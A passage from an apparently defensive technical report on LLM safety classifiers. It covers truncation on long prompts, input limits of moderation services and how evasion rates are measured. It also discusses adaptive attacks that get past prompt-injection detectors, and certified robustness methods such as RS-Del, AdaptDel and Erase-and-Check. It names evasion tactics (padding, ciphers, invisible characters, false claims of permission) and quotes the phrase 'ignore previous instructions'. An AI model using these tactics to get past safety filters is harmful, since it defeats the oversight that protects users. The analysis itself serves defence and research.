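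On harmful and harmless prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the comparison of internal states had an AUROC of only 0.554, close to guessing. On prompts of up to 256 tokens it had been 0.742. Ronchetti then tried three repairs. The first was a second set of 100 examples, all longer than 512 tokens, for use with any prompt over 256 tokens. The second replaced MiniLM with an encoder that reads up to 32,768 tokens. The third scored the prompt at every 256 tokens and averaged the two highest scores. The results on long prompts, averaged over two language models, were as follows:

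| Version | Internal states | Text encoder | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| With long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| With the new encoder as well | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| With window scores as well | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The long examples raised the combined score from 0.721 to 0.886 without adding delay, and the other two repairs then lowered it. Window scores did improve the results from the internal states, which reached 0.828. A developer who wants to improve a classifier on long texts should therefore check whether its examples or training data include long texts before replacing the model.

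The best result in the table, 0.894, came from an encoder that ignored everything after the first 256 tokens. Truncation did little damage because these were natural prompts, and the harmful ones tended to be harmful throughout. Any part was enough to judge them. When Ronchetti scored the first, middle and last 256 tokens separately, each had an AUROC of more than 0.8. The audit doesn't cover texts in which someone has hidden a short harmful passage, so its results can't justify truncating such texts.

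The repairs mostly failed on a different task, checking whether a source passage supported an answer. The answer came after the passage, so MiniLM's limit cut it off in every text of more than 1,000 tokens. Longer examples raised the AUROC of the internal states only from 0.556 to 0.607, and window scores lowered it to 0.562. The drop isn't surprising, since the language model hadn't yet reached the answer when it produced the earlier scores. The same difficulty affects any harmful message whose meaning depends on comparing distant parts of the text.

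MiniLM did no better than guessing on this task even on texts short enough to fit, so truncation wasn't its only problem. For texts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, a mixed set of short and long examples raised the AUROC of the internal states from 0.710 to 0.853.

### Input limits of commercial services

Operators who rent a moderation service often don't know the underlying model's window. They have to rely on the documented limits, which may refer to something other than that window.

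Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a service that detects prompt attacks, accepts up to 10,000 characters per call for the user's prompt and another 10,000 for documents, according to its documentation. Longer inputs produce an error. This is safer than silent truncation if the operator's system blocks the message when it receives an error. If the system lets messages through when the filter fails, overlong inputs are not checked at all.

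Some software splits the text automatically. According to its documentation, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the AISIX gateway sends text to Microsoft's service in chunks of at most 10,000 characters and never truncates it. The gateway checks the chunks one after another and doesn't limit their number. If each call took a fifth of a second, a document of 500,000 characters would need 50 calls and 10 seconds. By default, the gateway blocks the request if a check fails or times out.

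One of Amazon's published limits is on the rate of calls, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) doubles to 50 per second. This restricts how much traffic a customer can send but doesn't show how much text the classifier can read at once. The service can also report how much text it checked. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* lists the number of characters guarded and the total, so an operator can compare them and hold back any text that was only partly covered.

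### Shorter texts or longer windows

The simplest remedy is to reject any text that doesn't fit in the window. Drupal's *Input Length Limit Guardrail* describes such a setting for websites, with a default limit of 5,000. The operator can set the limit in characters or tokens and apply it to the last message or the entire conversation. If the chatbot receives the entire conversation, limiting only the last message doesn't limit the total length.

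A character limit doesn't guarantee that a text fits in the classifier's window, because encoded text breaks into more tokens than plain English of the same length. At the rates in the earlier example from *Broken-Token*, 2,000 characters are about 420 tokens in plain English and about 950 in a Caesar cipher. A safe length check has to count tokens with the classifier's own tokenizer.

A strict cap on message length removes truncation and splitting completely, which no other remedy does. It suits comment sections and simple customer service chatbots, where few legitimate messages exceed 400 words, but a chatbot that summarizes reports would be useless with one. The system could instead accept long text and pass the chatbot only the part that the classifier has read. Zhou and colleagues note that this gives a strong guarantee but reduces the chatbot's usable window to the classifier's.

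Encoders with longer windows avoid this loss. ModernBERT, released in 2024, can read 8,192 tokens according to *GovRelBench* (2025), and *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) mentions a prompt-injection classifier based on it. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a version extended to 32,768 tokens. On an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre GPU, its median time was 94 milliseconds for about 1,000 tokens and 3.5 seconds for about 8,000, so eight times the text took 37 times as long. With ten requests at once, the shorter texts took nearly a second each and the longer ones exceeded the GPU's memory.

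A longer window lets the classifier read distant sentences together, but it also admits more filler. The guards in the tests by Chen and colleagues had long windows and still missed most harmful passages in the longest texts. A long-context encoder therefore suits messages of moderate length whose parts depend on each other, but it is a poor substitute for splitting a 50-page document into windows. Training on examples with appended text may reduce dilution, and certificates can cover limited amounts of inserted text, but neither helps with text that the classifier never reads.

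Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce dilution inside the model. They found a few parts of each guard's attention mechanism that focus strongly on the harmful passage, and divided the raw attention scores in those parts by a number below 1. In the earlier example, dividing the important token's score of 4 by 0.5 gives 8, which raises its weight among 500 filler tokens from about 10% to about 86%. The gains in practice were smaller, because the method changes only some parts of the model and magnifies misplaced attention. The average F1 of six guards rose from 64.9 to 76.4, and the false alarm rate rose from 17% to 22%.

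Cutting the text into chunks raised F1 to 82.0, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 29%. The guard first checked the whole text, and the system kept the verdict if it was "unsafe". Otherwise, the guard checked the text in chunks whose size depended on the text's length. For the longest texts, the guards processed about three times as many tokens as before. The increase in false alarms would be hard to accept where harmful texts are rare.

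### Combining evidence from several windows

If each window contains only weak evidence, the system can add it up. Zhou and colleagues propose to ignore the part of each score that harmless long texts often reach, and to add the remainders when at least two neighbouring windows exceed that level. They set the level at about 0.109, the score that 99% of their harmless examples stayed below. In one of their cases, three neighbouring windows scored about 0.318, 0.322 and 0.316. All of them were below the threshold of 0.5, but the remainders add up to

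0.209 + 0.213 + 0.206 = 0.628

so the system flags the text. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the rule on this one case and acknowledge that its resistance to adaptive attacks is an open question. They also expect the level to need adjustment for other kinds of text and for very long harmless documents. A sum has an obvious weakness there, since a long document on a sensitive topic may have many slightly suspicious windows.

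Adding scores also can't restore meaning that was lost when the text was split. If "You have won a parcel" and "Send the delivery fee today" each score 0.02 because they are innocent alone, their sum is only 0.04. In this case, it is better to combine the windows' internal representations before classifying them. Stefan and Nisioi do this by taking the highest value of each number across all the windows. The final layer then receives one list that can contain information from both sentences, and it can be trained to detect the combination. The method performed slightly better than truncation, which shows that it is workable, but they didn't test it on harmful text or against attackers.

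### A slower second reading

An operator can also run a fast classifier on every message and a slower method on a few. Zhou and colleagues suggest joining the most suspicious fragments and scanning them again. If the classifier ranks the two parcel sentences above the gardening advice, they would appear side by side in the second scan. The system could also send long texts with intermediate scores to a larger guard. Both methods keep the average computation per message low if most messages are short, but they depend on the first scan to select the right fragments or texts.

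Astroware intends HaloGuard's sliding window mainly for checks that run after the message has gone through. The user doesn't have to wait for these checks, so the operator can use a small stride and many passes. A late check can still identify an abusive account or supply training examples, but it can't take back an answer the user has already read or an email an AI agent has sent. If an agent can take such actions, the system should finish checking a long document before the agent acts on it, even if this takes several seconds.

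## What counts as a successful evasion

Studies can mean different things by "attack success rate". An alteration works only if the classifier passes the altered text and the recipient understands or acts on it. In their study of overlong prompts, Zhou and colleagues require both conditions for success, but their bypass rates measure only the first. They checked the second on selected prompts that had already passed the classifier.

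A classifier's job is to keep harmful text from reaching the recipient, so a test of the classifier only needs to check whether the recipient could understand the text. A test of the whole system needs to check whether the recipient acted on it, for example whether the chatbot complied or the customer paid the delivery fee.

### Three percentages from one test

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful messages to a spam classifier, which catches 900. The tester then alters and resends all 1,000, and the classifier catches 540, all among the 900 it caught before. Of the 360 newly missed messages, 200 still make sense and 160 are too garbled to read.

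| Figure | Calculation | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate | 360 / 900 = 40% | "Simple changes beat spam filter 40% of the time" |
| End-to-end rate | 200 / 900 = 22% | "Only one disguised message in five works" |
| Overall miss rate | 460 / 1,000 = 46% | "Filter misses nearly half of disguised spam" |

All three headlines are accurate. The 46% is the highest partly because it includes the 100 messages that the classifier missed before anyone altered them. The 40% leaves those out but includes the 160 messages that nobody can read. A study that reports only the 40% therefore makes the alteration look nearly twice as effective as it is.

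The lowest figure, 22%, can also understate how much the alteration helps the sender. If the sender tries every message in plain form first and then in altered form, 300 of the 1,000 get through intelligibly. The classifier misses 100 of these in plain form and the other 200 only after they are altered, so the alteration triples the number of successes.

A headline evasion rate can also be the best result rather than the average. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch et al., 2025) reports evasion rates of up to 100%, but the average for attacks that altered characters was lower against every detector tested.

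### When the message arrives damaged

The gap between the first two percentages depends on how much the alteration impairs the recipient. Early research on jailbreaks often ignored this effect. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), most earlier automatic scoring methods gave scores that were too high because they rewarded answers in which the model was willing to help but unable to say anything useful.

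In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless questions to measure how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They trained models to refuse subjects such as maths, where anyone can check an answer, and then applied eight jailbreaks. All eight got past the refusals on maths questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

More capable models lose much less accuracy to jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest thinking setting, partly because the larger models could read ciphers that Haiku couldn't. One automated attack got 92 to 100% of 25 test prompts past Anthropic's own classifiers while reducing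 the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

An operator with a strong model behind the classifier should therefore expect the end-to-end rate to be fairly close to the evasion rate. The evasion rate predicts the end-to-end rate much less well when the recipient is a small model or a person looking at Morse code.

### Which messages belong in the test

The evasion rate counts only messages that the classifier catches in their original form, because a sender gains nothing by disguising a message that would pass anyway. This can greatly reduce the number of messages in a test. Zhou and colleagues started with 5,000 prompts labelled malicious. Before any alteration, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught only 1,266 of them, about 25%, and the 22M version caught 890. IBM's 125M filter caught 1,510 of 10,000 texts from another collection.

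The 86M model caught nearly all the English attacks in Meta's own test, so the classifier's weakness is probably not the only reason that prompts labeled malicious get through. Some labels may be too loose. One of the "malicious" prompts asks what the previous instructions are, then asks for reassurance that the chatbot's healthcare articles will make the user feel confident about health decisions. The first request could be an attempt to extract hidden instructions or just curiosity, and the second is harmless. The labels may also use a different definition of harm from Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to detect only attempts to override instructions. The remaining cases would be real misses, such as attacks worded unlike those in the training data.

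If the other 3,734 prompts are all harmless, the classifier missed nothing before alteration, but if they are all attacks that it should have caught, it missed 75%, and most senders wouldn't need to alter anything. Reading a random 200 of them would show roughly how many are attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) read ten prompts that another study had listed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable.

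Evasion rates are also a bad way to compare classifiers, because the denominator differs from one classifier to the next. Suppose a second spam classifier catches 500 of the 1,000 plain messages and 400 of the altered ones. Its evasion rate is 20%, half that of the first classifier, yet it catches 140 fewer altered messages. A weak classifier can get a low evasion rate by catching only the most blatant messages, which are hard to disguise. Readers can notice this when a study gives the raw counts.

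Some tests don't include a plain version of the attack for comparison. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a scanner based on Prompt Guard 2 blocked none of 19 bundles of files that contained attacks. This doesn't establish an evasion rate of 100%, because nobody knows how many the scanner would have caught in plainer form, or whether it read the part of each bundle that held the attack. The sample is also small, so a scanner that catches 15% of such bundles would still block none of 19 about one time in twenty.

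### Attempts and judges

Attack success rates usually count goals, not attempts. If a tester tries ten alterations of each message and counts a success when any of them passes, then alterations that each have an independent 5% chance produce a rate of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

This equals the evasion rate in the example above, where each message had a single alteration. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that took the best of 392 responses for one jailbreak but only a single response for its rival. A jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2, an older chatbot, 50 times each. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests, while the best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88%.

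Resending the same prompt works on chatbots because their answers vary at random. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so a sender has to change the text between tries. Operators can make this harder by limiting how many flagged messages an account may send.

Someone also has to decide whether the second condition is met, and in large tests this is usually another model. If r is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, then

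measured rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

Of the 360 newly missed messages in our example, 200 are intelligible, so r is about 56%. A judge with t = 90% and f = 30% would accept 180 of the intelligible messages and 48 of the garbled ones. That would give an end-to-end rate of 228 / 900, or 25%, instead of 22%. The error can vary from one alteration to another. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that nonsense-text attacks may produce the kind of confused answers that judges tend to misclassify as successes.

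### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set contains attacks that are written in advance and not revised. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which covers Prompt Guard 2 86M and other detectors, states that its attackers get no feedback and don't adapt. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they represent senders who copy a known trick and move on if it fails.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticizes popular public prompt collections for repeating outdated attacks and for including harmless examples so simple that a classifier can score well by flagging words like "ignore". *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines the separate problem of how classifiers perform on data that differs from their training data, even when nobody adapts an attack to them.

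An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these, including Prompt Guard, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

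These results are strong evidence that a low score on a fixed test is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, but weak evidence about everyday traffic, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who could see the detector's confidence score. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. An operator can hide the scores and limit the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks.

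A follow-up from 2026 allows a comparison with no defence at all. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, planted instructions in documents that an AI agent had to read. They counted a success when the agent carried the instructions out. With Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the average success rates were:

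| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

It is safer to compare the table's rows than its columns, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered 40. He and colleagues chose those 40 because a simple attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. PIGuard stopped about nine tenths of the fixed attacks that succeeded without a defence, and apparently none of the adaptive ones. Its rate against adaptive attacks is slightly worse than no defence, but by only 4 of 240 trials. He and colleagues were also introducing a rival defence, so they had a reason to want the existing ones to look weak.

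The rates are far below those of Nasr and colleagues, partly because the small model often failed to carry out the planted task even without a filter. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that one automated adaptive attack got 93% of its prompts past Prompt Guard. In tests by He and colleagues, the same method succeeded against Prompt Guard in only 22.5% of cases. The two evaluations used different prompts and models, and they also defined success differently. *SelfGrader* counted prompts that passed the filter, while He and colleagues counted tasks that the agent carried out.

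*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from chatbots. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while ordinary program code that checked the replies let no secrets out in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to classifiers, because searching for a known secret is much easier than recognizing harmful meaning. It also doesn't prove that the check is unbreakable, because another attacker might find a way past it.

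### How often attackers alter text

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, analysed prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running AI coding tools. Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* reports no sophisticated encoding. Usually, the attackers claimed to have permission for what they were asking, and the model complied. In other cases, they divided the work into innocent-looking parts or switched to a model without safeguards.

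Logs like these show what attackers typed, which a laboratory test can't. They suggest that errors of judgement mattered more than unreadable text, since a classifier that processes every character still can't determine who owns a server. But the logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and more skilled attackers may work differently. Talos describes the collection as "a significant corpus", which doesn't give the total needed to calculate a rate. The logs also concern coding tools, whose users may have little in common with people who post spam comments. They don't show whether a small classifier ever scored the prompts.

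Attackers also have no reason to encode a request if simply claiming to have permission works. Zhu and colleagues observe that stronger safeguards have pushed attackers towards more complex methods, so these logs may contain no encoded requests because the safeguards were weak.

Other records do contain concealment, such as Microsoft's count of more than a million emails a day with invisible characters. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the first case it has observed of a web page with instructions meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

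*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey so far, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on only 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 instances, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Many were written by site owners who wanted to keep AI systems from copying their content. None of the 13 models tested followed the instructions more than 8% of the time, so the end-to-end success rate would have been low even if a filter had missed all of them.

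However, the survey can't measure evasion. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 plain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so their count is a lower bound. The search would have missed misspelled or encoded versions, which a classifier might also miss.

How much altered messages matter to an operator depends on their share of harmful traffic. If 5 of 100 harmful messages are altered, the classifier from the first example misses 10% of the 95 plain ones, which is 9 or 10. It passes 46% of the altered ones, and if 56% of those are intelligible, about 1 gets through in usable form. Altered messages would have to make up about 28% of harmful traffic to produce as many successes as plain ones. An operator can estimate the real share by normalizing and decoding a week of stored messages that the classifier passed, scoring them again, and having people read the ones whose verdict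 changes.

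## Certified robustness

Results like those in the last section depend on which attacks the testers tried. If a classifier catches 500 altered versions of a spam message, it might still miss the 501st. A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier's decision stays the same for every version within some limit. For text classifiers, the limit is usually an edit distance, and the largest distance the proof covers is the certified radius. If a classifier flags a message with a certified radius of two words, it also flags every text a sender can make by inserting, deleting or replacing up to two words in that message.

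The proof of this has to come from the way the classifier works, because there are too many versions of a message to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 6 × 10³² ways to replace six words in a 20-word message. A proof of this kind holds whatever the attacker knows. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the system and unlimited computing power. This makes certificates attractive, because adaptive attacks have broken many published defences.

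A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but the verdict may be wrong. A classifier that passes every text has an unlimited certified radius because its verdict never changes, but it misses every harmful text. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which the verdict is both correct and certified at a given radius.

### Voting on copies with missing words

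The main way to certify a text classifier is to add random noise to the text many times and let the noisy copies vote. RS-Del uses deletion as the noise:

1. Copy the text, deleting each word with a fixed probability p.
2. Let an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, judge what is left.
3. Repeat this many times with new random deletions.
4. Return the verdict that most copies received.
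5. Calculate from the vote how many edits the verdict is certain to survive.

At p = 0.9, each copy of a 50-word message keeps about five words. Classifiers trained on whole texts generally do badly on such fragments, so developers train the base classifier on texts with random deletions.

Deleting words also protects against insertions and substitutions, because two texts that differ in only a few words often produce the same fragment when the deletions happen to remove the words that differ.

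Huang and colleagues first used the method to detect malicious programs, treating each program as a sequence of bytes. They certified correct verdicts for 91% of their test files at a radius of 128 bytes. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to text and extended the proof to classifiers with more than two categories. In one example, an attack program fools an unprotected spam filter by inserting two words into an email. The smoothed filter still flags the email, with a certified radius of three.

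### How far edits can move the vote

Let μ be the share of copies of the original message that the base classifier calls harmful. Suppose that the sender inserts r words. Each inserted word disappears from a copy with probability p, so all r of them disappear from a share pʳ of the copies. What remains is the same mix of fragments that the original would have produced, and the base classifier calls a share μ of them harmful. Even if it calls every other copy harmless, the share of harmful votes for the altered message is

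share ≥ pʳ × μ

The message stays flagged as long as this is more than one half. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99:

6 insertions: 0.9⁶ × 0.99 = 0.526

7 insertions: 0.9⁷ × 0.99 = 0.474

The verdict is therefore certain to survive six inserted words, but not seven.

For substitutions, we can pair each copy of the original with a copy of the altered message that has the same positions deleted. In a share pʳ of the pairs, all the replaced words are gone and the two copies are identical. The other pairs make up 1 − pʳ of the total. At worst, they contain only harmful votes for the original and only harmless votes for the altered message, which leaves

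share ≥ μ − 1 + pʳ

With the same numbers, this is 0.521 for six substitutions and 0.468 for seven, so the radius is again six.

Deletions do much less damage. If the sender removes r words, the copies of the shorter message look like those copies of the original that happened to lack the same r words. These make up a share pʳ of the original's copies. Only 1 − μ of the original's copies received harmless votes, and even if all of them belong to this group,

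share ≥ 1 − (1 − μ) / pʳ

For 37 deletions, this is 1 − 0.01/0.0203, or 0.507, and for 38 it falls below 0.5. The sender can remove 37 words without changing the verdict, because the original vote already included many copies without those words. If the sender mixes all three kinds of edit, the certificate covers six edits in total.

An operator normally has only the altered text, so Huang and colleagues start from the text received and ask whether the classifier would have judged the original differently. Undoing an insertion is a deletion, so the limits for insertions and deletions swap. If a message passes with 99% of the votes and the sender only inserted words, the classifier would also have passed the original as long as the sender inserted no more than 37 words. An operator could send messages that pass by a narrow vote for review, since a few edits might have changed the verdict.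 A wide margin doesn't prove that a message is harmless, because the classifier may have misjudged the original too.

### Estimating the vote

The number of possible fragments doubles with each word, so the system estimates μ from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If all 100 sampled copies are classified as harmful, μ is at least 0.05^(1/100), or 0.970, with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify six insertions at p = 0.9.

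Voting over more copies reduces errors when the vote is close. After six insertions, the true share of harmful votes may be as low as 0.526. A vote of 100 copies would then give the wrong verdict about 30% of the time, and 1,000 copies about 5%. The certificate applies to the exact vote share, which a system with few copies only approximates.

Operators can set the threshold at a value other than one half. Huang and colleagues made it adjustable because an attacker gains more from disguising a malicious file than from making a harmless one look malicious. If a safety classifier flagged any message with more than 10% harmful votes, the example above would have a radius of 21 insertions or 20 substitutions. But fragments are easy to misread, and the classifier would also flag every innocent message in which more than a tenth of them looked harmful.

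### What a larger radius costs

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six insertions at p = 0.9, because pʳ itself has to be more than one half. Raising the radius means deleting more of the text:

| Deletion rate | Most insertions or substitutions that a majority vote can certify | Words left, on average, from a 200-word message |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 40 |
| 90% | 6 | 20 |
| 95% | 13 | 10 |
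| 99% | 68 | 2 |

In the CERT-ED tests with a deletion rate of 90%, the median certified radius was six words for both spam email and unreliable news. Six is the maximum at that rate, so a better base classifier couldn't have raised it. The median for film reviews was two words. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on spam email and by 5.2 on film reviews.

A fixed deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. At 90%, a 1,000-word email keeps about 100 words, probably more than the classifier needs, while a 20-word message keeps two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore delete more from longer texts:

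deletion rate = 1 − k / (number of words)

where k is roughly the number of words to keep. The rate never falls below a chosen minimum. For spam email, they used k = 23 and a minimum of 90%, so a 460-word email has a deletion rate of 95%. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best k in each group.

An insertion now also changes the deletion rate slightly, so the simple formulas no longer apply. Instead, a program tries a radius of one, then two, and so on, checking every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at each radius until it can't rule out a different verdict.

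Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa-base, an encoder of about 125 million parameters, on four datasets. They used 1,000 copies of each text for the verdict and another 4,000 for the certificate. The radii below are average numbers of words, and texts that the classifier misjudged count as zero.

| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing | CERT-ED: accuracy, radius | AdaptDel: accuracy, radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy, radius |
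|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (star ratings of reviews) | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (spam email) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, which is fair in comparison with the older smoothed classifiers. But on Yelp, AdaptDel is 12 points less accurate than plain RoBERTa, and it certifies robustness to changes of less than one word on average. On spam, AdaptDel+ loses about one point, which raises the error rate by about half, from 2.0% to 3.1%. Where harmful texts are rare, an operator needs to know how many of the extra errors are false alarms, but the accuracy figures don't separate false alarms from misses.

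The results probably differ between datasets because of how the evidence is spread through the text. A spam email tends to have suspicious words throughout, so a random tenth of it still looks like spam, while a three-star Yelp rating may depend on a single "but". When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95%, accuracy on spam fell only from 98.2% to 97.7%, while accuracy on Yelp fell from 67.9% to 48.4%. A safety classifier is likely to receive both kinds of text. A long scam email should still be recognizable after heavy deletion, but one harmful sentence in an otherwise ordinary message may not be.

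Very short messages are a harder problem. With a deletion rate of 90%, 59% of the copies of "You have won a parcel" contain no words. The base classifier has to give these empty copies the same label. If the label is "harmless", the scam passes, and if it is "harmful", the system flags every five-word message.

Smoothing may also help against edits outside the certified radius. Huang and colleagues ran five automated attacks on 200 texts from each of three datasets. One attack that replaces words reduced AdaptDel's accuracy on film reviews from 86.5% to 57.5%, and reduced the accuracy of a classifier with adversarial training from 94% to 6%. Part of this advantage could come from the test's limits, because an attack counted as a failure if it reached 3,000 queries or two hours, and a time limit favours a slower defence.

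### A certificate from a single pass

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid voting altogether. Their method, LipsLev, calculates the most that one character edit can change the classifier's scores. The Levenshtein distance in the title is the ordinary edit distance. The certified radius is then

radius = (lead of the winning category) / (largest change per edit), rounded down

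If "harmful" leads "harmless" by 2.5 points and one edit can change the lead by at most 1 point, two edits cannot change the verdict. The limit on how much one edit can change the lead is calculated by multiplying the limits of the classifier's layers. The product is normally so large that the certified radius, the number of edits guaranteed not to change the verdict, is zero. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore train the classifier to keep the product at 1.

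The certificate is exact rather than statistical, and the calculation is 4 to 7 orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. The method works only for convolutional classifiers, which slide short filters along the text. None of the current safety classifiers described earlier has this design, and the proof doesn't cover the attention mechanism in encoders like BERT.

On AG-News, a collection of short news items in four equally common topics, LipsLev correctly classified and certified 38.80% of the texts at a distance of one character and 13.93% at a distance of two. Its results beyond one character are very weak, since a classifier that labelled every text "sports" would score 25% at any distance.

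### Do certificates cover the attacks that matter?

The protection that a radius gives depends on the unit that the certificate counts. These are the distances between "You have won a parcel" and some altered versions:

| Altered message | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| "You have won a parsel" | 1 | 1 |
| "You have won aparcel" | 1 | 2 |
| "You have won a lovely parcel" | 7 | 1 |
| One invisible character added to every word | 5 | 5 |
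| Caesar cipher: "Brx kdyh zrq d sdufho" | 17 | 5 |

LipsLev would need a radius of seven character edits to cover one added adjective. A word-level certificate needs a radius of only one, and the same radius covers one misspelled word, however badly the sender garbles it. CERT-ED and AdaptDel apply their deletions before the tokenizer splits the text, so the certificate holds however many tokens the garbled word becomes. This is an advantage for the tokenizer problems in this report, because one wrong letter can amount to several edits under a certificate that counts tokens.

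However, a sender can put an invisible character into every word of a 30-word message without changing what a human reader sees. This takes 30 word edits, far outside a radius of six. Normalization can partly solve this problem. If the system removes invisible characters and replaces look-alikes before smoothing, the certificate only has to cover the remaining differences. If a sender adds 30 invisible characters and misspells two words, only the two misspellings then count as edits.

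Padding adds too many words for the method to handle. Certifying 500 inserted words by majority vote would require a deletion rate above 99.86%, which would leave about 87% of the copies of a 100-word message empty. Encoding a message changes every word, so a certificate that covers the encoded message must also cover every other text of the same length. The classifier would then have to give the same verdict to "You have won a parcel" and "See you at lunch tomorrow", which are five substitutions apart.

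A more basic limit is that edit distance is only a stand-in for meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. "You have not won a parcel" is one word away from the original. If two messages are one edit apart and deserve different verdicts, a classifier that judges both correctly can't certify either at a radius of one. An accurate classifier can therefore certify only small radii on short messages.

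The remaining difficulty is computing time. AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ took between 1.8 and 4.1 seconds per text on an A100. In Fastino's tests, a guard with 8 billion parameters took about half a second for 1,024 tokens on the same type of processor, so full certification cancels the time saved by using a small model. An operator can reduce the time by certifying only a test set and using fewer copies for live traffic. If the time falls in proportion, 100 copies would take roughly 36 to 82 milliseconds. This delay is acceptable, but a vote among fewer copies is less reliable when it is close, as described above.

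### Erasing the end of a prompt

Other certificates target attacks on chatbots, in which the sender often adds a string of odd-looking text to a request. Erase-and-Check, the method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), tries to remove the addition before a safety filter judges the request. The basic version works as follows:

1. Check the whole prompt with the filter.
2. Erase the last token and check again.
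3. Continue until d tokens are gone.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

If a sender adds up to d tokens to the end of "You have won a parcel", one of the versions is the original message, so the filter catches the extended message whenever it would have caught the original. The guarantee works with any filter that always gives the same text the same verdict, and it needs no vote or statistics. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defences for chatbots, reports that the method's original tests gave certified accuracies of 92% and 99% with two different filters. These figures are the shares of harmful prompts with no added tokens that the filters catch.

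The number of checks depends on where the sender may add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens:

| Position of the added tokens | Largest number of added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* gives running time as the method's main limitation. A small classifier can feasibly check the 21 versions in the first row, especially if a GPU processes them together, but it can hardly check the number required in the other two rows.

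Checking extra versions of a message adds false alarms, just as checking extra windows does. Erasing words can also turn an innocent message into a suspicious one. For example, removing the last six words of "You have won a parcel of land in our village raffle" leaves the scam message "You have won a parcel". In the original tests, accuracy on safe prompts fell as the method erased more tokens.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. If the sender also misspells "parcel", erasing the end of the prompt still leaves the misspelled message, which the filter may miss.

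### A certificate based on measured attacks

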